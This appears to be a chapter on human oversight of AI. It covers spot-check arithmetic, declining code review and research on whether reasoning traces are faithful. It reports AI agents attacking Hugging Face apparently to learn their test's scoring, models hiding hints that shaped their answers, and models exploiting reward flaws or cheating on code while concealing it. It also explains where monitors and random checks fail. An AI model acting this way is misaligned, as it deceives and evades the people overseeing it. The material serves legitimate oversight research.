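At the end of 2015, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI over how much human effort checking would take. Yudkowsky was defending the "online genie", which describes its plans to people and waits for their verdict. Christiano objected that it needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would rapidly become impractical. If people also need advice from other AI systems to make a decision, and those systems need human decisions too, the total effort can grow exponentially. If each decision required ten others, one decision at the top would require 1,000 at the third layer down.

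Christiano preferred an agent that predicts what its user would say. He compared a hypothetical genie that is safe as long as it consults people with a copy he called a pseudo-genie. When the original would ask its user a question, the copy asks only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts her answer and acts as if she had given it. Christiano claimed that the copy would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original would have failed too. He also made the stronger claim that if the user behaves sensibly, the wrong prediction would have to seem obviously and badly wrong. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't give an order that will foreseeably kill her.

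In his reply, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weaker claim only "so long as nothing goes wrong". One thing that could go wrong is that the user's behaviour changes. A person who has answered the last 99 questions knows things she wouldn't know if the AI had only simulated her answers. For example, a programmer might approve 99 small changes to the payment code and realise at the hundredth that together they have removed a safeguard. If the agent had only predicted her first 99 approvals and then asked her about the hundredth change, she could not have seen the pattern.

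Rare objections are another difficulty. Yudkowsky imagined something important that a person would say in at least one round of commands out of 100. If she had an independent 1% chance of raising this objection in each round, the chance that she would raise it at least once in 100 rounds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But in any single round the best guess is that she won't, so an agent that always acts on her most likely answer would never act on the objection. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would anticipate the objection by the hundredth round, so he added the case of a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds, with no final round at which the error becomes plain. An agent could instead draw its predicted answers at random in proportion to their probability, which would deal with the 1% objection only if the agent had the probabilities right.

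Yudkowsky also questioned what counts as an obvious mistake. In his example, a person can look inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts red for the tenth, which contains white ones. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's evidence but seems absurd to the person. He thought such new cases were the reason to keep real people involved.

By the end, Yudkowsky thought that he and Christiano mostly agreed on the weaker claim and differed over how well the AI systems worth building could predict people. He expected most of those systems to be unreliable at the most critical moments. Christiano accepted that no predictor is always right, but thought most errors about people would lead to harmless failures. They still disagreed about why people should be involved. Christiano thought people would contribute only abilities that the AI lacked, so a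 strictly superhuman AI would not need them. Yudkowsky agreed about early systems, but thought people would also have to settle questions of value that no amount of competence can answer.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had experiments to draw on. Christiano's point about cost has held up well, as the code review figures below show. Yudkowsky's examples show that a string of correct-looking predictions can miss what a real series of checks would have caught. Even an Arbital post that is optimistic about agents like Christiano's lists "keeping humans up to speed" as a research problem shared by all such approaches.

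### What occasional checks can catch

Christiano's pseudo-genie still consults its user now and then, so its safety depends partly on how much occasional checks can catch. Suppose an agent takes a long series of steps, 20 of which are bad, and each step has a 5% chance of being inspected. Each bad step has a 95% chance of escaping inspection, so the chance that all 20 escape is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

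That assumes that inspectors recognise every bad step they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching any particular bad step falls to 2.5%, and they catch none of the 20 with a probability of 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. In general, if inspectors look at a share r of the steps and recognise a share q of the bad ones they see, they miss all k bad steps with probability

(1 − rq)ᵏ.

To bring the 60% down to 5% without getting better at recognising bad steps, they would have to inspect about 28% of what the agent does. If there is only one bad step, inspecting 5% of the work catches it one time in 40. Random checks therefore offer little protection against a single disastrous action. They can expose a bad habit, but possibly only after many of the bad steps have taken effect.

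Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply the same arithmetic to AI laboratories, where AI now writes most of the new code. Under their proposal, independent auditors would choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it at short notice. Those people would have to explain, without help from AI, what the work does and why they did it that way. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to hold back any system that depends on the work until they could. The number of audits it takes to find at least one failure depends on how common failures are:

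| Share of work that would fail an audit | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers assume that auditors choose work at random, that failures are independent, and that auditors always recognise a failure when they examine one. If they recognised only half of the failures they examined, they would need 91 audits instead of 45 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure at a 5% failure rate. Bodkin and his co-authors expect a laboratory to manage about 17 audits in a quarter. With so few audits, auditors would need to look for signs of trouble as well as choosing work at random when failures are uncommon. The proposal has not yet had a real-world trial.

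People can also decide in advance which steps to keep for themselves. Under a principle called operator-looping, operators do the vital or dangerous parts of a task themselves wherever they can, as long as they understand what the system hands them and the delay doesn't make the system useless. In the billing case, the programmer could define what makes two requests the same payment, write the test for a double charge, switch the live system over to the new code, and leave the rest to the agent.

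Operator-looping has an advantage over approval because the programmer has to make a decision herself instead of just approving one. She also gets regular practice, which Bainbridge thought supervisors of automated plants needed and rarely got. But if she could do every vital step, she might not need the agent, and on hard tasks she won't be able to do some of them. She also has to know beforehand which steps are vital. She probably wouldn't have listed "decide whether to loosen a failing test", so she would still need to randomly check some of the steps she left to the agent.

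### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

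The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. In total there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

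| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not do less reviewing. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. In effect, the company did what Christiano recommended and handed most of the checking to software that stands in for the human reviewer. Unlike his pseudo-genie, the AI reviewers did not have to accurately predict what human reviewers would have said.

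The study also bears on approval fatigue, the tendency of people who receive many requests for approval to scrutinize them less and less. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many as before without comment. This pattern could reflect fatigue or careful reading that turned up nothing to object to, and the records can't distinguish the two. He and colleagues found some evidence against mere rubber-stamping. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

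Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These are short-term measures, and they miss faults that nobody has found yet, such as security holes. He and his co-authors take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI tool spending, so other companies may get less extra output for a similar loss of human review.

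Human review has also declined in open-source software. Bodkin and colleagues compared AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 with the same projects up to June 2026. The median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines on these fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests with traces of AI use, they fell to 36%. Accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools received the least attention. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% by 2026, or about 40% if the comparison covers only projects that were active throughout. Comments per line is a crude measure, since one good comment can deal with a 500-line change as well as a 50-line one.

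*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. About two-thirds (67.5%) of the AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved AI-assisted changes from these outsiders faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, while outsiders who worked without AI waited longer. This is hard to reconcile with the results from the software company, where AI-authored changes spent longer in review. Scrutiny probably depends more on a project's rules and its reviewers' time than on whether AI wrote the code.

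Bodkin and his co-authors argue that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for them to judge, which was the concern in much of the early writing about oversight. The company's figures support this argument. Even at the end, half of its pull requests were 61 lines or shorter, which an engineer can usually understand, and reviewers still left many of them unread. Some researchers who build AI have also largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and his co-authors quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

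### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how late people can respond when many agents work at once. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

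METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an independent investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed to them to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

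Reading the 70,000 items at half a minute each would take one person about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. No one could have kept up with the exchange by reading it over the three days, which is one reason developers use automated monitors. The investigators already knew that an attack had happened and roughly when, so they knew what to look for. Their findings came too late to limit this attack, but they can help OpenAI prevent another.

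Timing also matters for rules that require checks before an AI system's release. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, recent high-profile incidents have involved models not yet released to the public. A check just before release can't prevent harm a model does while its developer is still testing it.

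## Faithfulness: does the explanation report what produced the answer?

In an afternoon, the programmer could check every line of the billing change and every claim in the explanation above it. She still wouldn't know whether the agent wrote those lines because of the retry that the explanation identifies as the problem. That depends on the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reports the factors that caused the answer, which is different from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a reader.

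Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. They described a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, generates a text to go with it. The text will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the decision was made. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst possible outcome if, for example, a judge received it with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and took it for the program's actual reasoning.

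They also argued that people can't test faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Anyone who knew enough about the model's reasoning to rate the explanation wouldn't need it, so the ratings measure plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. A program could highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the program reached any answer.

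Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the question of the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm. A model could end up in any of four situations:

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model works out the third side with Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three sides and writes these steps. | The model recalls 30 from a similar problem in its training data and writes the Pythagoras calculation anyway. |
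| Wrong answer | The model takes the third side to be 5 + 12 = 17, writes this and answers 34. | The model copies 32 from a mistaken hint in the question and writes a calculation that ends in 32. |

A reader who checks the arithmetic learns whether the answer is right, but not whether the trace is faithful. The two traces in the top row could be identical word for word. The trace that ends in 34 is the most useful of the four for repairing the system, because it shows where the reasoning went wrong.

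An operator who has verified the answer still has a reason to care how the model got it, because a model that recalled 30 may fail when the sides are 7 and 11. People also say they want faithful explanations. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 people in the United States about AI for self-driving cars and for allocating donated kidneys. More than half rated truthful explanations of the AI's actual decision process as essential or very desirable.

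### Planting a hint

Since nobody can read off a model's reasons directly, researchers create a situation in which they know one of the causes. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
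4. Check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the hint must have caused the switch, because nothing else changed, and a faithful trace should mention it. If the model picks its words partly at random, some answers would have changed without the hint. The programmer could run a similar test by adding a colleague's guess, "probably the database", to the bug report and checking whether the agent changes its diagnosis and whether its paragraph gives the guess as a reason.

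Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and tested it on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position in the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified the wrong options in detail in their traces without ever mentioning the pattern.

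Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning traces before answering, which might have made the traces more faithful. Anthropic tested two such models in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. So the training probably helps a lot, but the rate also depends on the hints and the scoring, since the two studies got different figures for DeepSeek-R1.

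#### What happens when someone asks

Mehta (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, with 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025. In the main experiment, every question contained a hint at a wrong answer, either a tag marking the option as verified or a remark that a user who is usually correct believed it. After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning.

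| Instruction to the model | Trials | Trace mentioned the hint | Model confirmed seeing it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 1,908 | 20.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, with a notice that the reasoning is monitored | 1,911 | 21.8% | 98.9% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for hints and report them | 1,969 | 100% | – |

With the plain instruction, the rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding one model with very few trials, which had a rate of 57.1%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

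Instructing the models to report hints is not a reliable solution, because they often reported hints that weren't there. In 220 trials with the instruction but no hint, they reported one 68.2% of the time. At that rate, if one question in ten contained a hint and a model reported every real one, only about 14% of its reports would be correct. The instruction also seems to have made the models easier to mislead. In a separate comparison, they chose the hinted wrong answer 29.5% of the time without the instruction and 53.2% with it, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

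Mehta concludes from the gap between 20.7% and 99.4% that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out. The evidence for this is thin, because the question was still in the conversation when the follow-up came. A model could therefore find the hint by processing the text again, whether or not the hint had influenced its first answer. Mehta acknowledges that models may also have confirmed hints simply because someone asked about them.

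The 20.7% is also not comparable with Anthropic's 25%, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked what GDP stands for, and a tag in the question marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. If the tag had no effect on the answer, leaving it out was faithful.

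In the more worrying cases, the model gave the hinted answer and its trace did not mention the hint. This happened in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials in which the model was not told to report hints, though in some of these it might have given the same wrong answer without the hint. Mehta classes the follow-up reply as an admission in 65 of the 382 and as a denial in 317. Nearly all replies in these trials confirmed that the hint was there, so the model was presumably denying that it had affected the answer. An operator who asks whether the model saw a hint will therefore usually get a yes, but may learn very little by asking whether it changed the answer.

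Mehta compared seven kinds of hint and found that models most often followed hints about what a user believed. They followed these hints 45.5% of the time and mentioned them 43.6% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain because a program counted a mention whenever it found a phrase from a list, which included common phrases such as "note that", and nobody checked its counts by hand.

### Editing the trace

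The other main kind of test keeps the question the same and changes the trace. Lanham and colleagues developed several versions in 2023. After the model writes a trace, the experimenter deletes a step, inserts a mistake, cuts the trace off early or replaces all of it with dots, and the model answers from the edited version. For example, if a trace about the triangle says that the third side is 13, the experimenter can change this to 14. The model was using the written number if it now answers 31, but got the 13 from somewhere else if it still answers 30.

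These tests developed from older ones for programs that highlight the important words in a text. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how researchers erase the words the explanation ranks highest and expect the decision to change, or erase the lowest-ranked words and expect the decision to stay the same.

Whether or not the answer changes when a step is deleted, the result is hard to interpret. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace. The model may not have used that step, or it may have used it originally but reached the answer another way after the deletion, such as by recalling a memorised fact. If the answer does change, the model may have relied on the deleted step, or the edited text may have been so unlike anything the model would write that its behaviour became erratic.

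A trace can help for reasons unrelated to its content. Some models solve problems they otherwise fail when they are allowed to produce a string of meaningless dots first, because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it has to answer. Replacing a trace with many dots is therefore a different experiment from replacing it with a single "...".

### The argument that chain of thought is not explanation

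Barez and colleagues build these results into a general argument about reasoning traces, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer.
2. Tests show that reasoning traces often omit such factors or describe a route that the model didn't take.
3. The causes lie partly in how language models compute, so larger models and ordinary training can't be expected to remove them.
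4. A reader usually can't tell from the text which traces are faithful.
5. A trace on its own is therefore not enough to explain an answer, and anyone who uses it as an explanation should verify it by other means.

The definition in the first premise requires a trace to report the internal computations that mattered, not every one. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions: changing a step should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning and not on a hidden motive, the trace should disclose all critical factors, and the reasoning should be sound. The argument doesn't need the soundness condition, which fits badly with the other three. A model that reasons badly and reports it accurately, like the one that answered 34, is faithful. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not a strict requirement, but then list it among the conditions that are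 jointly necessary.

The hint experiments are only part of the evidence for the second premise. Models also make mistakes in a trace and correct them without mentioning it, for instance by calculating a triangle's third side as 16 and then adding the correct length, 13, to the other two. On very hard competition problems, models have sometimes written a nonsensical step and still produced the right solution.

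The third premise rests on the difference between a text, which goes one step at a time, and a neural network, which does many things at once. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8 and do the division in parallel. A single line of reasoning can report at most one of these. But this premise is the weakest, at least as a prediction, because much of the direct evidence comes from small models such as Llama-2 7B, as Barez and colleagues concede, and the jump from 7% to 59% between the two DeepSeek models suggests that training can change a good deal.

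The fourth premise has an exception, since a careful reader can see a trace change 16 to 13. But a reader can't tell from the trace that the model used an unmentioned hint or a memorised answer.

People who build AI systems often still assume that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety claim depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI (40%).

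One objection is that people also invent reasons after the fact, yet we don't dismiss human explanations as worthless. Barez and colleagues respond that a doctor or an official can be questioned and their answers checked against documents, whereas people often use traces with no such check. They add that training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text, and that developers may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. They still consider traces useful for communication and monitoring. Monitoring requires less of a trace than explanation does, because a trace can reveal a bad plan without reporting everything behind it.

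### The reply: unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of the argument. They argue that a trace can omit the hint without being unfaithful. A few sentences can't include everything in a vast parallel computation, so the trace may be an accurate but incomplete summary. In their view, the hint test measures whether a model reports one particular influence, and a trace could pass it by mentioning a hint that had no effect.

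They first repeated the test on three small models and got the usual result, with at least 80% of the traces omitting the hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the traces that omitted it.

In one test, they replaced the trace with three dots. For some models and hints, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60% for one model, so those traces had helped produce the answer. In another test, taken from Tutek and colleagues, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and then had it answer without a trace. If the answer changed, the model's stored knowledge of that step had helped produce it. For one model, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained such a step.

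#### Trying again

If a trace leaves out the hint only for lack of space, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava had the models write 128 traces for each question and kept the n traces that led to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the hint about a Stanford professor, this reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. With hints in the form of tags or black squares next to an option, it barely rose.

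They take the steep rise as a sign of incompleteness and the flat lines as a sign of real unfaithfulness. But different rates of mentioning the hint in a single trace would produce both patterns by chance alone. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it about 89% of the time. With a 0.1% chance per trace, that would happen less than 2% of the time. An operator normally reads only one trace, so even at the 13% rate she would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

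#### Separating two routes

Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace. It needs two questions, one with the hint and one without, and the trace that the model wrote for each. The experimenter can then mix them:

- The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added to the question but the old trace stays.
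- The indirect effect is the change when the question stays free of the hint but the trace is the one written under its influence.

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint or the new trace. If adding the hint alone raises it to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If inserting the new trace alone raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points, so the hint influences the answer more through the trace than directly.

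Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that never mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for tags and usually smaller for black squares. They found similar effects in some settings with two larger models. So these traces influenced the model's answer and weren't just added after it had settled on one.

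This shows that a trace can affect the answer even when it omits the hint, but not that the trace tells the reader why the model gave that answer. A hint can lead a model to write a one-sided case for option C, which can then push the model towards C. The trace would have a large indirect effect, but a reader would still believe that the evidence favoured C, when the model chose it because of a remark about a professor. A trace can help cause an answer and still not meet Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which requires an accurate account of the reasoning.

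The dispute is partly about definitions, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness and Zaman and Srivastava don't. Both groups agree that some traces are unfaithful. For an operator, an omission matters if the missing factor would have changed her decision. She loses little if the agent's paragraph leaves out one of five reasons for placing the lock where it is, but leaving out the loosened test is a serious omission under either definition.

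The tests are also weaker than their percentages suggest. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, notes that every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, that the verdicts can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them is still an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

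### Looking inside: the sum of 36 and 59

Both sides of the dispute recommend evidence from inside the model. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in these, called features, that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features were active on a particular prompt and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others, tracing the path from the words of the question to the answer.

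In 2025 Anthropic used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the model's features worked like entries in a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives the rough size of the sum. Others settled the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. A rough size in the nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

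When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. As Barez and colleagues point out, this description left out the lookup features. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, so checking either of them would not have revealed the mismatch. The model had presumably learned to add by predicting text and learned to explain addition from the explanations that people write, and nothing in its training had to connect the two.

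This case is fairly harmless, and the model could not have used the description to reach its answer because the description came afterwards. A second example is closer to what worries operators. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out several steps that arrived at 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8. The graph showed that the model had chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes the model as first deciding on the number and then finding the steps that get there. This trace is worse than incomplete, because it presents 4 as the result of steps that were chosen to reach it.

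Attribution graphs are explanations, so they too can be unfaithful. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues train a more readable component to imitate parts of a model, substitute it for those parts, and trace the resulting replacement model rather than the original. If the replacement reaches the same answer by a different route, the graph will show the wrong route. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model, for example by suppressing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

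### Reading activations as words

Researchers have to build and interpret an attribution graph for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a quicker but cruder method, which translates activations into lists of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

Each layer of a language model updates the activation vector, h, that it receives from the layer before. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method called the logit lens applies W to the vector at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works quite well near the end of the model but badly at earlier layers, because the layers don't all represent information in the same way.

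The new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, adds a correction. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change to h at one point in a text affects the final vector there and at all later points. They average this over 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix J for each layer, and the lens reads an activation by computing

softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Averaging over many prompts matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, as opposed to its effect in one particular text.

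In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence correctly. During the word "crookedly", the readout showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the output, so a reader would have seen no sign of the calculation.

#### Does the lens show what the model uses?

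The words in the readout could match the answer by coincidence, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the link by changing the activations. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The readout just before the answer showed "Soccer", and the model output "soccer". When they swapped the part of the activation that represented soccer with the part for rugby, the output changed to "rugby".

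They also split the model's representations of concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. A model's reports about itself therefore seem to depend on a small share of its internal activity. This may help explain the addition example, although the study doesn't test this. If the lookup features lie outside that small share, the model can't describe them and would have to give the textbook method instead.

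The lens can also show a gap between what a model writes and what it is disposed to say. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two options, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The written argument was fluent and gave no sign of reluctance, but the readout just after the forced words contained a strong "BUT". This signal was much weaker when the model had to begin with its preferred option.

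Auditors would want to use the lens on models that conceal something. One test model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in an ordinary model's readouts. The logit lens, applied to the test model at the same points, showed neither word.

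### Why the translations need checking

Even a word that really is in the activations can have several meanings. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it for a program to validate credit card numbers, the readout contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while an ordinary model's contained "code" and "request". They interpret the words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the same words were already common earlier in training, after the model had been trained on documents about cheating but before the training in which it learned to cheat. At that stage the words might have reflected those documents. An auditor who saw only the readout couldn't tell a model that was about to cheat from one that associated programming with stories about cheating.

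The lens also misses a lot, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. Apart from some experimental extensions, it covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and most of the activation lies outside what the lens can express. An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

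The way a translation method is trained can make its translations wrong. The tuned lens, another such method, is trained to predict the model's final output from its earlier activations, so on problems with a hidden intermediate step it tends to skip that step and show the answer. On 3² − 2, for example, it might show "seven" while the model was still representing nine.

Other methods, which Barez and colleagues call activation verbalization, have a language model describe activations in words. Full sentences are easier to read than a list of tokens, but they bring back the faithfulness problem. The activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, so the describing model could guess what a sensible model would be thinking and write that down. The description would be plausible and often correct, but it would fail in the unusual cases the operator wanted to catch. Barez and colleagues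 class the evidence from these methods as coarse or correlational.

Developers can check a translation in the same ways they check a trace. They can plant a known fact or aim in a model and see whether the translation reveals it, check that the translation doesn't show it when it hasn't been planted, and alter the activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The J-lens has passed some tests of each kind, all run by its inventors.

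#### Is any of this fast enough?

Barez and colleagues judge that detailed methods such as attribution graphs take a lot of computing power, don't scale to the largest models and usually analyse an answer after the model has produced it. A developer could use a graph to investigate why an agent loosened a test, but not to stop it from doing so.

The J-lens takes much less compute, because its matrices need to be computed only once. For a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, with activation vectors of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, reading one layer takes about 1.1 billion multiplications per token. The model needs about 70 billion to produce that token, so the reading adds less than 2%. Scoring a single word such as "secretly" takes a few thousand multiplications, so a program could watch for a short list of words as the agent works.

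Computing the readouts is therefore fast enough for online checking, but reading them is too slow. A 2,000-token reply read at 25 layers produces 50,000 lists of words, and each may need interpretation. Software would have to choose which lists a person sees, and somebody would have to measure how often that software raises false alarms on ordinary work. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study and audit models, which is easier than using it to stop an agent in the middle of a task.

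Limited access is another obstacle. Researchers can apply the J-lens to models whose weights are public, but a company that rents an agent over the internet normally receives only text. The billing programmer can plant a hint in a bug report and compare two runs, but she would need the agent's developer to inspect the activations behind the paragraph.

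## Legibility: can a reader find the error?

On an ordinary working day, the programmer reads the paragraph above the change and some of the code, then decides whether to accept it without running experiments on her agent. How well she decides depends partly on the paragraph's legibility, which is how easily a given reader can follow an explanation and find an error in it. The same sentence can be legible to an expert but not to a beginner. If the paragraph mentions "a lock around the payment", a payments engineer may ask whether two servers share the lock, while a new hire can understand every word and not think to ask.

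Making an explanation easier to follow can make its errors harder to find. Suppose the agent drafts two versions of its paragraph. The short one is three smooth sentences about the retry, the lock and the passing tests. The long one is clumsy, but it includes a command that reproduces the double charge, and it mentions that one test now accepts a result it used to reject. Most readers would probably call the short version clearer, but they would be much more likely to notice the loosened test in the long one.

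Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, often because an explanation came with it. Anyone who knows the right answers can count such cases, but the count can be unfair to the reader. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. She has no better policy than to accept everything the AI tells her, even though she will occasionally accept a mistake. Fok and Weld would therefore judge her strategy, and consider it sound if she relies on the AI only where she expects it to do better than she would. An operator needs the count as well, because a sound strategy can still let a harmful payment through.

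### Explanations that work like certificates

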